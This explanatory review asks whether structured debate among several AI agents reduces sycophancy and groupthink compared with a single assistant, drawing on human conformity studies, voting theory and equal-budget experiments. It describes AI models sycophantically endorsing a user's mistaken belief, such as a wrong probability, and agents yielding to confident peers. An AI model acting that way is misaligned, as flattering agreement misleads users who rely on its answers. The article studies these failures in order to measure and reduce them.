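# Does structured disagreement among AI agents reduce sycophancy and groupthink compared with a single assistant?

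## The question, its terms and its roots in research on human groups

Structured disagreement among AI agents covers methods in which several agents argue, criticise one another or put forward rival views before a user relies on an answer. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own context, the text it works from. Researchers have proposed these methods as a remedy for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a view because someone holds it, even when the evidence or the model's own answer to a neutral question contradicts it. The idea draws on older research on juries, committees and boardrooms, in which psychologists asked whether a dissenter makes a group think better.

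Suppose a user writes to an assistant: "I tested positive for a disease that 1% of people have. The test catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people, so there's a 90% chance I'm ill, right?" The correct figure is about 8%. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so 9 of the 108 people who test positive are ill. An assistant that answers 8% when someone poses the problem neutrally but agrees with this user's 90% is sycophantic, whereas one that answers 90% both times is making an error in probability.

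If three agents discuss the same message, one of them may work out the 8% and persuade the others, and then the group agrees less with the user than the single assistant did. But the other two may have dropped 90% only because the first agent sounded sure, in which case the group will be wrong the next time a confident agent is wrong. The user may also ignore a correct answer that contradicts him, or put too much trust in a wrong one because three agents endorsed it. So there are three separate questions, and a study can answer any one of them without answering the others: does the group agree less with a mistaken user, do its members think independently of one another, and is the user better off?

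### Terms

User-directed sycophancy is sycophancy towards the person who asks. Peer-directed sycophancy is the same failure between agents in one discussion. Conformity means moving one's answer towards that of the majority, and it need not be a mistake. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines conformity in model agents in nearly these words, and finds that it raises accuracy when the early majority is reliable and spreads confident errors when it isn't. An agent that gives way to a single assertive peer shows peer-directed sycophancy but not conformity, because one peer is not a majority. If an agent joins the majority because the majority's argument is good, it conforms without being sycophantic. Many experiments record only whether the answer changed, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

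Groupthink occurs when a group settles on a shared view without independently examining the alternatives. Its usual symptom is premature consensus, in which the group agrees before it has considered the correct answer or the decisive evidence. For example, three agents reach premature consensus if they settle on 90% before any of them has used the 1% figure.

It also matters whether the agents all run one model (a same-model group) or different models (a mixed group). Agents have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same questions. Assigned dissent is opposition that an agent or person voices on instruction, as a devil's advocate does.

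Calibration is how closely a user's stated confidence matches their accuracy. Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. Reactance is the anger and resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to decide.

### What is compared with what

| Arrangement | What happens | What the user reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One assistant | A single model answers once | One answer |
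| One assistant asked for several sides | The same model sets out rival positions in a single reply | One reply with several positions |
| Independent vote | Agents or samples answer without seeing one another's work, and a program counts the answers | The majority answer |
| Open debate | Agents answer, read one another's answers and arguments, and may revise over several rounds | A joint answer, sometimes with the discussion |
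| Two debaters and a judge | Two agents defend opposed answers, and a person or another model decides between them | The verdict, unless the user is the judge |
| Panel | Several agents or personas state their views side by side | All the views, with the decision left open |

"Multi-agent debate" normally means open debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, distinguishes this by purpose from debate before a judge. In open debate, the agents revise to improve a joint answer, whereas arguments before a judge are meant to help someone assess an answer they may be unable to produce or check unaided. Debaters with fixed opposing sides have little reason to give in to each other, and the judge becomes the weak point instead. Because the risks differ, a good result for one design is poor evidence for the other.

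Panels add a complication of their own. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, distinguish multi-persona systems, which show a user several perspectives at once, from multi-agent systems, which divide and coordinate work behind the scenes. The personas typically run on the same underlying model and may share context and memory. A reader can therefore see four voices where a single model, with a single set of blind spots, wrote all of them. (Their paper is a literature review with a design proposal, and it calls for user studies without reporting any.)

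Three agents that each answer a question once and then revise twice produce nine answers, and they also read a good deal of text during the revisions. If this group beats a single model that answered once, the discussion may have helped, or nine attempts may simply be better than one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each attempt is right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent. A majority vote of nine attempts is then right about 73% of the time without any discussion. To credit the discussion, a researcher needs a matched-budget baseline, meaning a single model or an independent vote that uses the same amount of computation as the debate. According to Qian, several evaluations that made comparisons of this sort found that debate does not reliably outperform repeated independent sampling or one well-prompted model.

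Tests of sycophancy need further controls. If the single assistant sees the user's opinion and the debating agents don't, the debate will look less sycophantic even if debating itself has no effect. Hiding the opinion from the single assistant would have achieved the same result with less computation. And if a panel makes users more careful than one plain answer does, the number of voices can be credited only if the panel also does better than one assistant that lists several sides.

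### Dissent in human groups

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes Solomon Asch's classic experiment on yielding to a group. A college student sat among others whom the experimenter had secretly coached, and each said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of 18 trials, the coached students all named the same wrong line. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and most answers were still correct, so the subjects showed independence as well as conformity.

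Errors rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities added little. Breaking the unanimity mattered far more than the size of the majority. Subjects with one truthful partner erred a quarter as often. To test whether the partner helped by being right or merely by dissenting, Asch put in a dissenter who chose a line even further off than the majority's, and errors fell to 9%. A dissenter who was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority cut the majority's effect by only about a third, and the subjects' remaining errors were mostly moderate. So an ally need not be correct to be useful. But when the partner joined the majority after six trials, the subjects' errors jumped to about the level of those who had never had a partner.

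Later work confirms the effect but finds it somewhat smaller. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 subjects and five coached participants per group. The error rate was 33%, falling to 25% when correct answers earned money, and conformity on political statements was 38%. They also cite an average of 25% over 44 strict replications from Bond and Smith's *Culture and conformity*. That meta-analysis covered 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

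The reasons people yield matter for any comparison with machines. In Asch's interviews, some subjects had concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some suspected an optical illusion but followed the majority anyway. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative influence when they give in to be accepted. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* describes the usual way to separate the two, which is to compare people's public answers with their private ones.

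In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups of presidential advisers had made disastrous decisions, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, because members kept their doubts to themselves and took one another's silence for agreement. One of his remedies was to have a devil's advocate at meetings. Later critics objected that Janis worked backwards from famous decisions whose outcomes he already knew, which made it easy to find the symptoms he was looking for. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in 1993 that research had given the full theory little support. In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using newer records, and put more weight on the presidents' political calculations than on group dynamics. "Groupthink" is still a good name for an outcome, but the theory of what causes that outcome is much less secure.

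Experimenters meanwhile tested the remedy in two forms. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan; in dialectical inquiry, they also defend a counter-plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy improved decisions over an expert's unopposed recommendation, but could not establish the same for dialectical inquiry. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, reported that both techniques improved on expert advice without conflict. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies practising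 managers, so the two bodies of work may not be measuring the same thing. Schwenk's comparison also uses a weak baseline, an expert whom nobody contradicts, which corresponds to the single plain answer in the AI studies.

In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes two experiments on dissent. In one, people deliberated by computer over compensation in an injury case, and all the messages they read from the others were scripted. Some encountered no dissent, some encountered a sincere dissenter who argued for a high award, and some read the same arguments from a person the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, those who faced the sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position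 they already held.

People may discount a devil's advocate because they doubt that he believes what he is arguing. The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore included one who openly held the view the experimenter had asked her to argue, but this didn't help. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions to a management problem than any of the three versions of the role. Neither experiment had a correct answer for a group to find, so they show an effect on thinking but not whether dissent improves accuracy.

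*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reported a compatible result from 201 employees and managers. Some of the three-person groups agreed from the start and some contained a real minority. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. This doesn't contradict Schwenk, because assigned dissent can be more effective than no dissent and still less effective than sincere dissent.

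### What could carry over to models

Fear of exclusion probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, because an agent has no standing in the group to lose. An agent may still yield to the group, because its training text is full of people giving way politely. Ghosh and colleagues also trace the agreeableness of chatbots to training that aims at helpfulness and engagement. The behaviour could then look like normative influence but need a different remedy. A secret ballot, for example, helps people by sparing them embarrassment, which an agent may not feel.

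Informational influence carries over more easily, since other agents' answers enter an agent's context as text, like any other evidence. But Asch's subject could reasonably treat seven other people as seven separate observers, whereas three copies of one model provide less evidence than three witnesses. How much less is a question for theory. It is also reasonable to hypothesize that gaining an ally, or having one desert, affects agents as it affected Asch's subjects. Open debate makes such desertion more likely because it lets a lone dissenter change its answer.

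Sincerity is the hardest part of the human research to apply to AI agents, because every agent acts on instructions. The nearest equivalent is a difference in answers that exists before the discussion begins, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used with people and which is not the same as telling agents to disagree. Qian had committees of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. The committees used versions of GPT-5.6, and mixed groups also included Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5 to 19.3% for agents told to be hostile. Yet in every configuration, agents ended on the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. This is neither good nor bad, since opinion questions have no right answer, but it means that a heated discussion is weak evidence that any agent reconsidered.

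Nemeth's findings may apply almost directly to a panel, where the listener is a person. A user who knows that the developer told one of the voices to object is in much the same position as Nemeth's participants who faced the devil's advocate.

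## What theory predicts when agents share a model or copy one another

The mathematical case for asking a group goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, and each votes independently with the same probability, above one half, of being right. Then the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) includes independence among the theorem's key assumptions, and groups of AI agents violate this one most obviously. Agents that run the same model share its mistakes even before they communicate, and agents that read one another's answers can copy them.

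### Five agents, each right 70% of the time

Take five independent agents answering a question with two options. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so the vote is right 83.7% of the time, almost 14 points more often than a single agent.

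Now suppose that with probability 0.6 all five agents give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. They might all have learned the same half-true claim from the same web pages. Otherwise they answer independently, as before. The vote is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837 = 0.755. The group loses more than half of its advantage over a single agent, even though each agent is as accurate as before. Adding agents can't fully restore that advantage, because even a very large group is right with a probability of only about 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, compared with 0.837 for five independent agents.

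Copying can make agents agree without making them more accurate on average. Suppose the five agents answer independently, and then one randomly chosen agent at a time adopts the answer of a randomly chosen peer until all five agree. Whatever the split between right and wrong answers, each step is as likely to turn a right agent wrong as a wrong agent right, so the expected number of right agents never changes. Since the process can only end with all five right or all five wrong, a group that starts with two right agents has a 40% chance of ending with all five right.

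| Agents right at the start | How often this happens | Result of an immediate vote | Chance that copying ends on the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | wrong | 0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | wrong | 20% |
| 2 | 13.2% | wrong | 40% |
| 3 | 30.9% | right | 60% |
| 4 | 36.0% | right | 80% |
| 5 | 16.8% | right | 100% |

Multiplying the second column by the last and adding the results gives 70%, the accuracy of one agent. Copying sometimes corrects a group whose majority would have been wrong, but it more often misleads one whose majority would have been right. The agents' average accuracy is 70% both before and after copying, so a researcher who tracked only that average would miss the change. The group loses the independence of its errors, which had made its vote more accurate than a single agent.

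### Debate as a martingale

Random copying is a crude model of debate. Choi, Zhu and Li proved a similar result in *Debate or Vote* (2025) for agents that weigh what they read. Each agent in their model assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent counts how many times each answer appears among those it can see, including its own, and adds that count to the answer's weight.

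If every agent starts with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, each is right 70% of the time. If four of the five first-round answers are right, the weights become 11 and 4, and an agent's belief in the right answer rises to 73.3%. If only two are right, the weights become 9 and 6, and the belief falls to 60%. On average, 3.5 of the five answers are right, so the expected belief after the round is (7 + 3.5) / 15, or still 70%. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

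The theorem concerns each agent's belief, and a majority vote taken after the debate can still become less accurate. In this example, the majority answer is right 83.7% of the time in the first round and 82.6% in the second. Accuracy falls because all five agents have updated on the same five answers and now lean toward the same answer. The drop is small after one round because the starting weights are large compared with five new answers.

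The result assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees, including itself. This is true when the agents are identical and all see one another, but it can fail when agents see only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle agent sees both neighbours and the end agents see only the middle one. If only an agent at one end answers correctly, the three end up with different beliefs, and the assumption no longer holds for the next round.

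The martingale property can also fail for individual agents in mixed groups. If all agents see each other's answers and hold their beliefs equally firmly, the group's pooled belief is still expected to stay the same from round to round, but individual agents move towards the average. A strong agent that debates weaker ones is therefore expected to get worse while they get better.

As a check, the researchers ran five agents on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for five rounds and measured their average accuracy. It stayed within six points of its starting value on six of seven benchmarks, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%, which looks more like harm than a fair game.

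The larger limitation is the update rule. Agents in the model count one another's answers and ignore the arguments that come with them. The theorem therefore establishes that tallying other agents' answers gives no expected improvement. It doesn't cover whether reading their arguments helps, which is what advocates of debate care about.

### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that an agent first infers a "latent concept", roughly its interpretation of the question, and then answers according to that interpretation. The agent treats other agents' answers as evidence about which interpretation is right. It weights each interpretation by multiplying the interpretation's prior weight by how well it fits the question and by how well it fits each peer's answer.

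This repeated multiplication produces an echo chamber. In the earlier example of the user who tested positive for a rare disease, the correct reading of the question is how likely a person with a positive test is to be ill, which leads to 8%. An agent might mistake this for how often the test catches the disease, which leads to 90%. Suppose an agent that has seen only the question favours the correct reading by 7 to 3, and that an answer of 90% is twice as likely under the mistaken reading as under the correct one. After one peer answers 90%, the odds are 7 to 6. After three such answers they are 7 to 24, and after five they are 7 to 96, so the agent gives the correct reading less than a 7% chance. The calculation assumes the five peers are independent, but copies of one model are not independent of each other.

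Estornell and Liu prove three results within this framework:

- In a group of identical agents, the chance that a round of debate changes the most likely reading approaches zero as the group grows.
- As the number of similar answers grows, the reading they share comes to determine the next answer on its own, and both the minority's answers and the question itself stop mattering.
- When agents share a misconception, the expected accuracy of the debate falls with each additional agent that holds it. By a misconception they mean a wrong reading that seems to the model to explain more than half of the relevant questions better than the right one does.

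This model and the martingale differ in how agents respond to a lead, and a debate in which the majority pulls everyone in is not a martingale. If all five agents in the running example adopted the majority's answer, the group would be right 83.7% of the time, the same as with a vote. This kind of echo chamber uses extra computation but is no more or less accurate than a vote. When the majority shares a misconception, both the debate and the vote fail. Random copying is worse than following the majority or voting, because it can overturn a correct majority.

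The assumptions are strong here too. Once an agent has settled on an interpretation of the question, neither the question's wording nor its peers' answers can influence its reply, which leaves little room for checking a peer's argument line by line. The first two results are also limits for very large groups and give no figure for a group of three or five. However, Estornell and Liu ran an experiment in which they fixed how many of eleven earlier answers agreed. As predicted, the more of them gave a particular answer, the more likely the tested models (GPT-3.5, Llama and Mistral models) were to give it too.

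They propose three changes to the procedure. *Diversity pruning* passes on only the answers that differ most from one another, so that ten copies of one answer no longer count ten times. *Quality pruning* passes on the answers closest to the question. *Misconception refutation* has a model list the errors in an answer, refute them and write a corrected version. The proofs that these changes work depend on quantities that nobody can compute, so in practice the two pruning methods compare sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This works poorly for arithmetic, where all the answers have similar embeddings.

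Diversity pruning also weakens a majority whether it is right or wrong, and a fluent wrong answer may be as close to the question as a correct one. Refutation seems the most promising of the three in principle because it checks content, but it depends on the model being better at finding errors than at avoiding them. In the experiments, the combined method matched or beat ordinary debate in nearly every comparison, though some of the changes made results worse when used alone. Estornell and Liu did not compare the combined method with an independent vote.

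### When talk can beat a vote

The most direct way for debate to stop being a fair game is for agents to recognise better arguments. In the copying example, suppose that when a right agent and a wrong agent meet, the wrong one changes its mind twice as often as the right one. A group that starts with two right agents then ends up right 77% of the time instead of 40%. Averaged over all starting points, the group is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the vote. Right answers must win about 1.45 times as often as wrong ones for this kind of debate to match the vote it replaced. If wrong answers win twice as often, perhaps because the agents that hold them sound surer, accuracy falls to 42.6%, far below that of one agent.

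Several theoretical papers add this kind of advantage to the martingale model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives each agent a private critique of what it has read, and shows that beliefs drift towards the truth if the critique tends to favour the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has agents report their confidence, and shows the same drift if confidence is correlated with correctness. It also finds that more varied first answers raise the chance of success at the start, but that the debate that follows still produces no drift on average. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues used a latent-concept model in 2025 to prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The theorems don't conflict, because they start from different assumptions about whether agents can tell good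 reasons from bad ones.

That ability probably varies with the model and the task. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the martingale as a null hypothesis, the pattern to expect if agents only mix their answers. Under the same procedure, Qwen2.5-3B stayed close to that pattern, while Qwen3-4B improved on the vote across rounds. Both are small models, and one pair can't show that stronger models generally escape the martingale, but it does show that the pattern doesn't hold for every model. The task matters because some arguments are much easier to check than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) argues that in reasoning problems, an agent with a correct step can present it in a form that its peers can verify. Peers can check a step such as "nine of every 108 people who test positive are ill" in this way, but not a bare recollection of the year a treaty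 took effect.

The model also fails when agents hold private evidence. If only one agent has the laboratory's report, its message gives the others information that a tally of their earlier guesses could not. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, cited by Qian, in which debaters argued before a judge. Debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, but results were mixed on tasks without this information gap. Copies of one model that all read the same message have no such gap.

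An outside check can also move a debate toward the correct answer. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised version in which any agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. On formal logic, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. Such a system can't be used on real questions because it needs the answer in advance, but a calculator, a proof checker or a test of a computer program can do part of the same job. When the researchers used the majority's answer instead of the correct one, with no outside check, accuracy was higher than in ordinary debate but, on average, no higher than with a plain vote.

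The running example gives a sense of how much is at stake:

| What the five agents do | Independent errors | One shared draw in 60% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote without discussion | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| Copy random peers until all agree | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| All adopt the majority's answer | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| All adopt the right answer if any agent has it | 99.8% | 81.9% |

The last row assumes that the agents always recognize the right answer if any of them starts with it. With independent errors, the group fails only if all five agents start out wrong, which happens 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% of the time. With shared errors, even this ideal debate is less accurate than a plain vote of independent agents.

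### How correlated the errors are

A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of votes. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their vote share varies as much as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. The shared draw in the example amounts to a correlation of 0.6, so the five agents have 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, effective votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones.

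The formula needs some care, because what the agents share matters as well as how much. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that shared influences limit a large group's accuracy only if they sometimes make its members less than 50% likely to be right. If each agent is right 85% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 55% of the time on the hard half, the agents' errors are correlated, but a large enough group still gets nearly everything right. If most agents believe the same falsehood on some questions, adding agents makes the group more likely to choose it.

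Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such shared falsehoods across different models. They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another, and asked how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the smaller set of models, the average was 60%, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the larger it was 42%, against 12.7%. (This is agreement given that both are wrong, so it can't go straight into the formula for effective votes.)

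Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same base architecture, but on the larger leaderboard each factor raised agreement by only about seven percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so a debate in which the right answer won could in principle have improved accuracy a lot. But that figure overstates what the models knew, since among 15 models answering multiple-choice questions some will be right by luck.

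*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities few people know. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models of the same family than between other models. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models to judge whether answers were correct, and found that the best three-model jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Both papers tested mostly small models on narrow tasks, and the exact numbers won't transfer to the strongest current systems.

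Sampling one model repeatedly gives answers that vary at random around that model's own tendencies on the question. *Multi-agent Scaling* explains that the accuracy of a large vote among copies of one model therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the other questions, adding samples makes the vote more likely to settle on a wrong answer. Giving the copies different instructions may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* describes an attempt to assign voters different reasoning strategies, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, and concludes that the idea fails.

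A group of different models is more likely to do well than copies of one model, because its members can tend towards different mistakes, but coming from different companies is weak evidence that they do. Mixing models can also bring in weaker members, whose votes may do more harm than their variety does good, as in the Colombian test. If several members come from one model family, *Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests holding a vote within each family and then counting each family's result as one vote. The paper's proof requires errors to be more alike within families than between them, which the Fermi study did not find.

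The user's message is another shared cause of error, and the one that bears most directly on sycophancy. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (Kim and Torr, 2025) extends the latent-concept model to leading questions. Asking which health risks the flavour enhancer MSG has been proven to cause, for example, shifts the model towards readings in which MSG is harmful. Five copies given this question all start with the same bias, before any of them sees another's answer. If a mistaken user lowers each agent's chance of being right from 70% to 40%, and the agents otherwise answer independently, a majority vote of five is right only 31.7% of the time, which makes the group more sycophantic than its members. Copying until all agree would leave accuracy at 40%, so the vote, which usually improves accuracy, reduces it here.

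### Predictions that experiments can test

If debate is a martingale, meaning that it leaves expected accuracy unchanged, agents should switch from right to wrong as often as from wrong to right. An experiment can count the switches in each direction, which is more informative than the final score. It can also show agents only their peers' answers in one condition and the full arguments in another. Under the martingale model, there is no reason to expect answers alone to improve accuracy. If arguments do better, the gain should be largest on problems where agents can check the steps and smallest on questions of recall.

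Estornell and Liu's framework predicts that a planted wrong answer becomes more persuasive as more agents repeat it, even when they add no new reasons. Removing some of the repetitions should therefore weaken the majority's influence. This should improve accuracy where the majority is wrong and reduce it where the majority is right, so an experiment has to report the two cases separately. Models borrowed from physics, as in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, predict a sudden change once conformity passes a threshold.

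Mixed-model groups should outperform same-model groups mainly on questions where the agents' first answers differ and at least one agent is right. If every model starts with the same mistake, debate can correct it only if an agent finds something new. In theory, a strong agent can also become less accurate when grouped with weaker ones, so a fair test compares the mixed group with its best member as well as its average member.

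When the user is mistaken, the prediction depends on which agents see the user's opinion. If all of them see it, and it makes each one more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group voting on the answer should agree with the user more often. If some agents see only a neutral version of the question, the user's opinion no longer contributes to their errors, and the group should be less likely to adopt the user's mistake. For a fair comparison, the single agent must then see the neutral version too.

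## Experiments on debate against a single model, on questions with known answers

These predictions are easiest to test on questions with known answers, because researchers can grade each agent's answer before and after it reads the others. Choosing a baseline is harder, because the same debate can seem very successful compared with one quick answer but a waste of computation compared with a vote among several answers.

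### The procedure, round by round

Most experiments follow a design that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, reuse it along with its prompts:

1. Each agent receives the question on its own and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Each agent receives the question again, this time with its own reply and those of the other agents. The prompt presents the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and asks for an updated answer.
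3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program takes the majority answer from the last round.

Suppose three agents answer the earlier question about the positive test with 8%, 90% and 90%. A vote now would give 90%, which is wrong. In the next round, the agent that answered 8% reads two replies that contradict it. It may persuade the others if it wrote out steps they can check, but it may also switch to 90%.

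Du and colleagues found that debate improved performance on arithmetic and reasoning tests, and other groups soon applied it to translation and to grading answers. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), Du's team saw the largest gains when the agents' first answers were varied and wrong in different ways. But none of these early studies gave the alternatives as much computation as debate.

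### Equal budgets

Three agents that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, so the baseline with the same budget is a vote among nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K (school word problems), 6.6 on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). The advantage disappeared on every test when debate was compared with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. In a separate trial with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through five.

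*Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues that voting is hard to beat because debaters have less room to reason after reading each other's messages. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens, the question takes up 200, and each of five agents writes a 500-token message. An independent voter has 3,800 tokens left for reasoning, while a debater that reads the other four messages has 1,800. If extra room for reasoning never hurts, debate can beat voting only when reading the messages helps the agent more than the lost room would have. *PACE* (2026), which reviews audits of this kind, reports that independent voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings where both had the same limit.

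In *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Duckworth and colleagues questioned the early results, as did Zhang and colleagues in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Qian counts both among the evaluations that found no reliable advantage for debate. Zhang's team did not reject group methods altogether, and in their subtitle they urge researchers to mix different models.

The size of the budget matters too. Qian cites *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), an equal-budget comparison, as evidence that debate or a similar way of combining answers can win at some budgets and independent voting at others. *Statistical Scouting* found that debate slightly beat voting on average, but losses on some questions cancelled many of its wins on others. A small average difference can therefore hide large effects in both directions, and a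 system that could predict which questions benefit from debate would do better than one that debated every question.

### Ten copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran one of the most closely controlled tests. They had ten copies of a small model debate for three rounds, counting the first answers as round one. Each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. They took the questions from GSM-Hard, which puts larger and stranger numbers into school word problems, and from a set they call MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

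Two control groups of ten agents also revised their answers twice and then voted. In the self-correction group, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In the unrelated-text group, each agent saw reasoning about different problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone changes the result.

| Model and test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
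| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

In the first row, debate beats a single answer by 33 points, and a researcher who stopped there would have reported a triumph. But agents that revised alone did slightly better, and agents that read about unrelated problems did better again. So most of the gain came from having another go. One likely reason is that the first prompt held the agents to four lines and the revision prompt for these problems did not. (Bertalanič and Fortuna also warn that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic.)

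Debate did worse than the better control in all six rows, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent had so much to read.

The self-correction group still uses ten agents and a vote, so Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a single agent with a larger token allowance and an instruction to work carefully. On MMLU-Hard, the single Qwen agent answered 66.7% of questions correctly using 619 tokens per question, compared with 60.7% using 17,401 tokens for the debate. But on GSM-Hard it answered only 43.5% correctly, 15 points below the debate, so they overstate the result when they describe the single agent as comparable to or better than debate across all models.

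Some of the results depend on the experimental settings. Debate with Ministral on MMLU-Hard first scored 26 points below self-correction, but a limit of 350 tokens had cut off 82% of the replies before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024, the gap shrank to the 3.3 points in the table. When the researchers made Qwen's sampling more random, its self-correction score on MMLU-Hard fell to 60.0%, just below debate's 61.7%. Every row except the first uses only 100 questions, run three times, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

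### How a lively debate loses accuracy

On GSM-Hard problems, the average Llama agent was right 36.9% of the time after debate and 32.2% after self-correction. Voting raised accuracy to 39.3% among the debaters and 41.0% among the self-correcting agents, gains of 2.4 and 8.8 points. Voting added more after self-correction than after debate in five of the six combinations of model and test. This is what theory predicts when agents copy one another and their errors stop being independent.

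Counting how many answers changed does not reveal the problem. Take 1,000 individual answers, of which 600 are right before a round of debate:

| | Right after the round | Wrong after the round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, 220 answers switch between right and wrong, so the agents are responding to one another. A wrong answer is more likely to become right (25%) than a right answer is to become wrong (20%). Accuracy still falls from 60% to 58%, because more answers were right to begin with.

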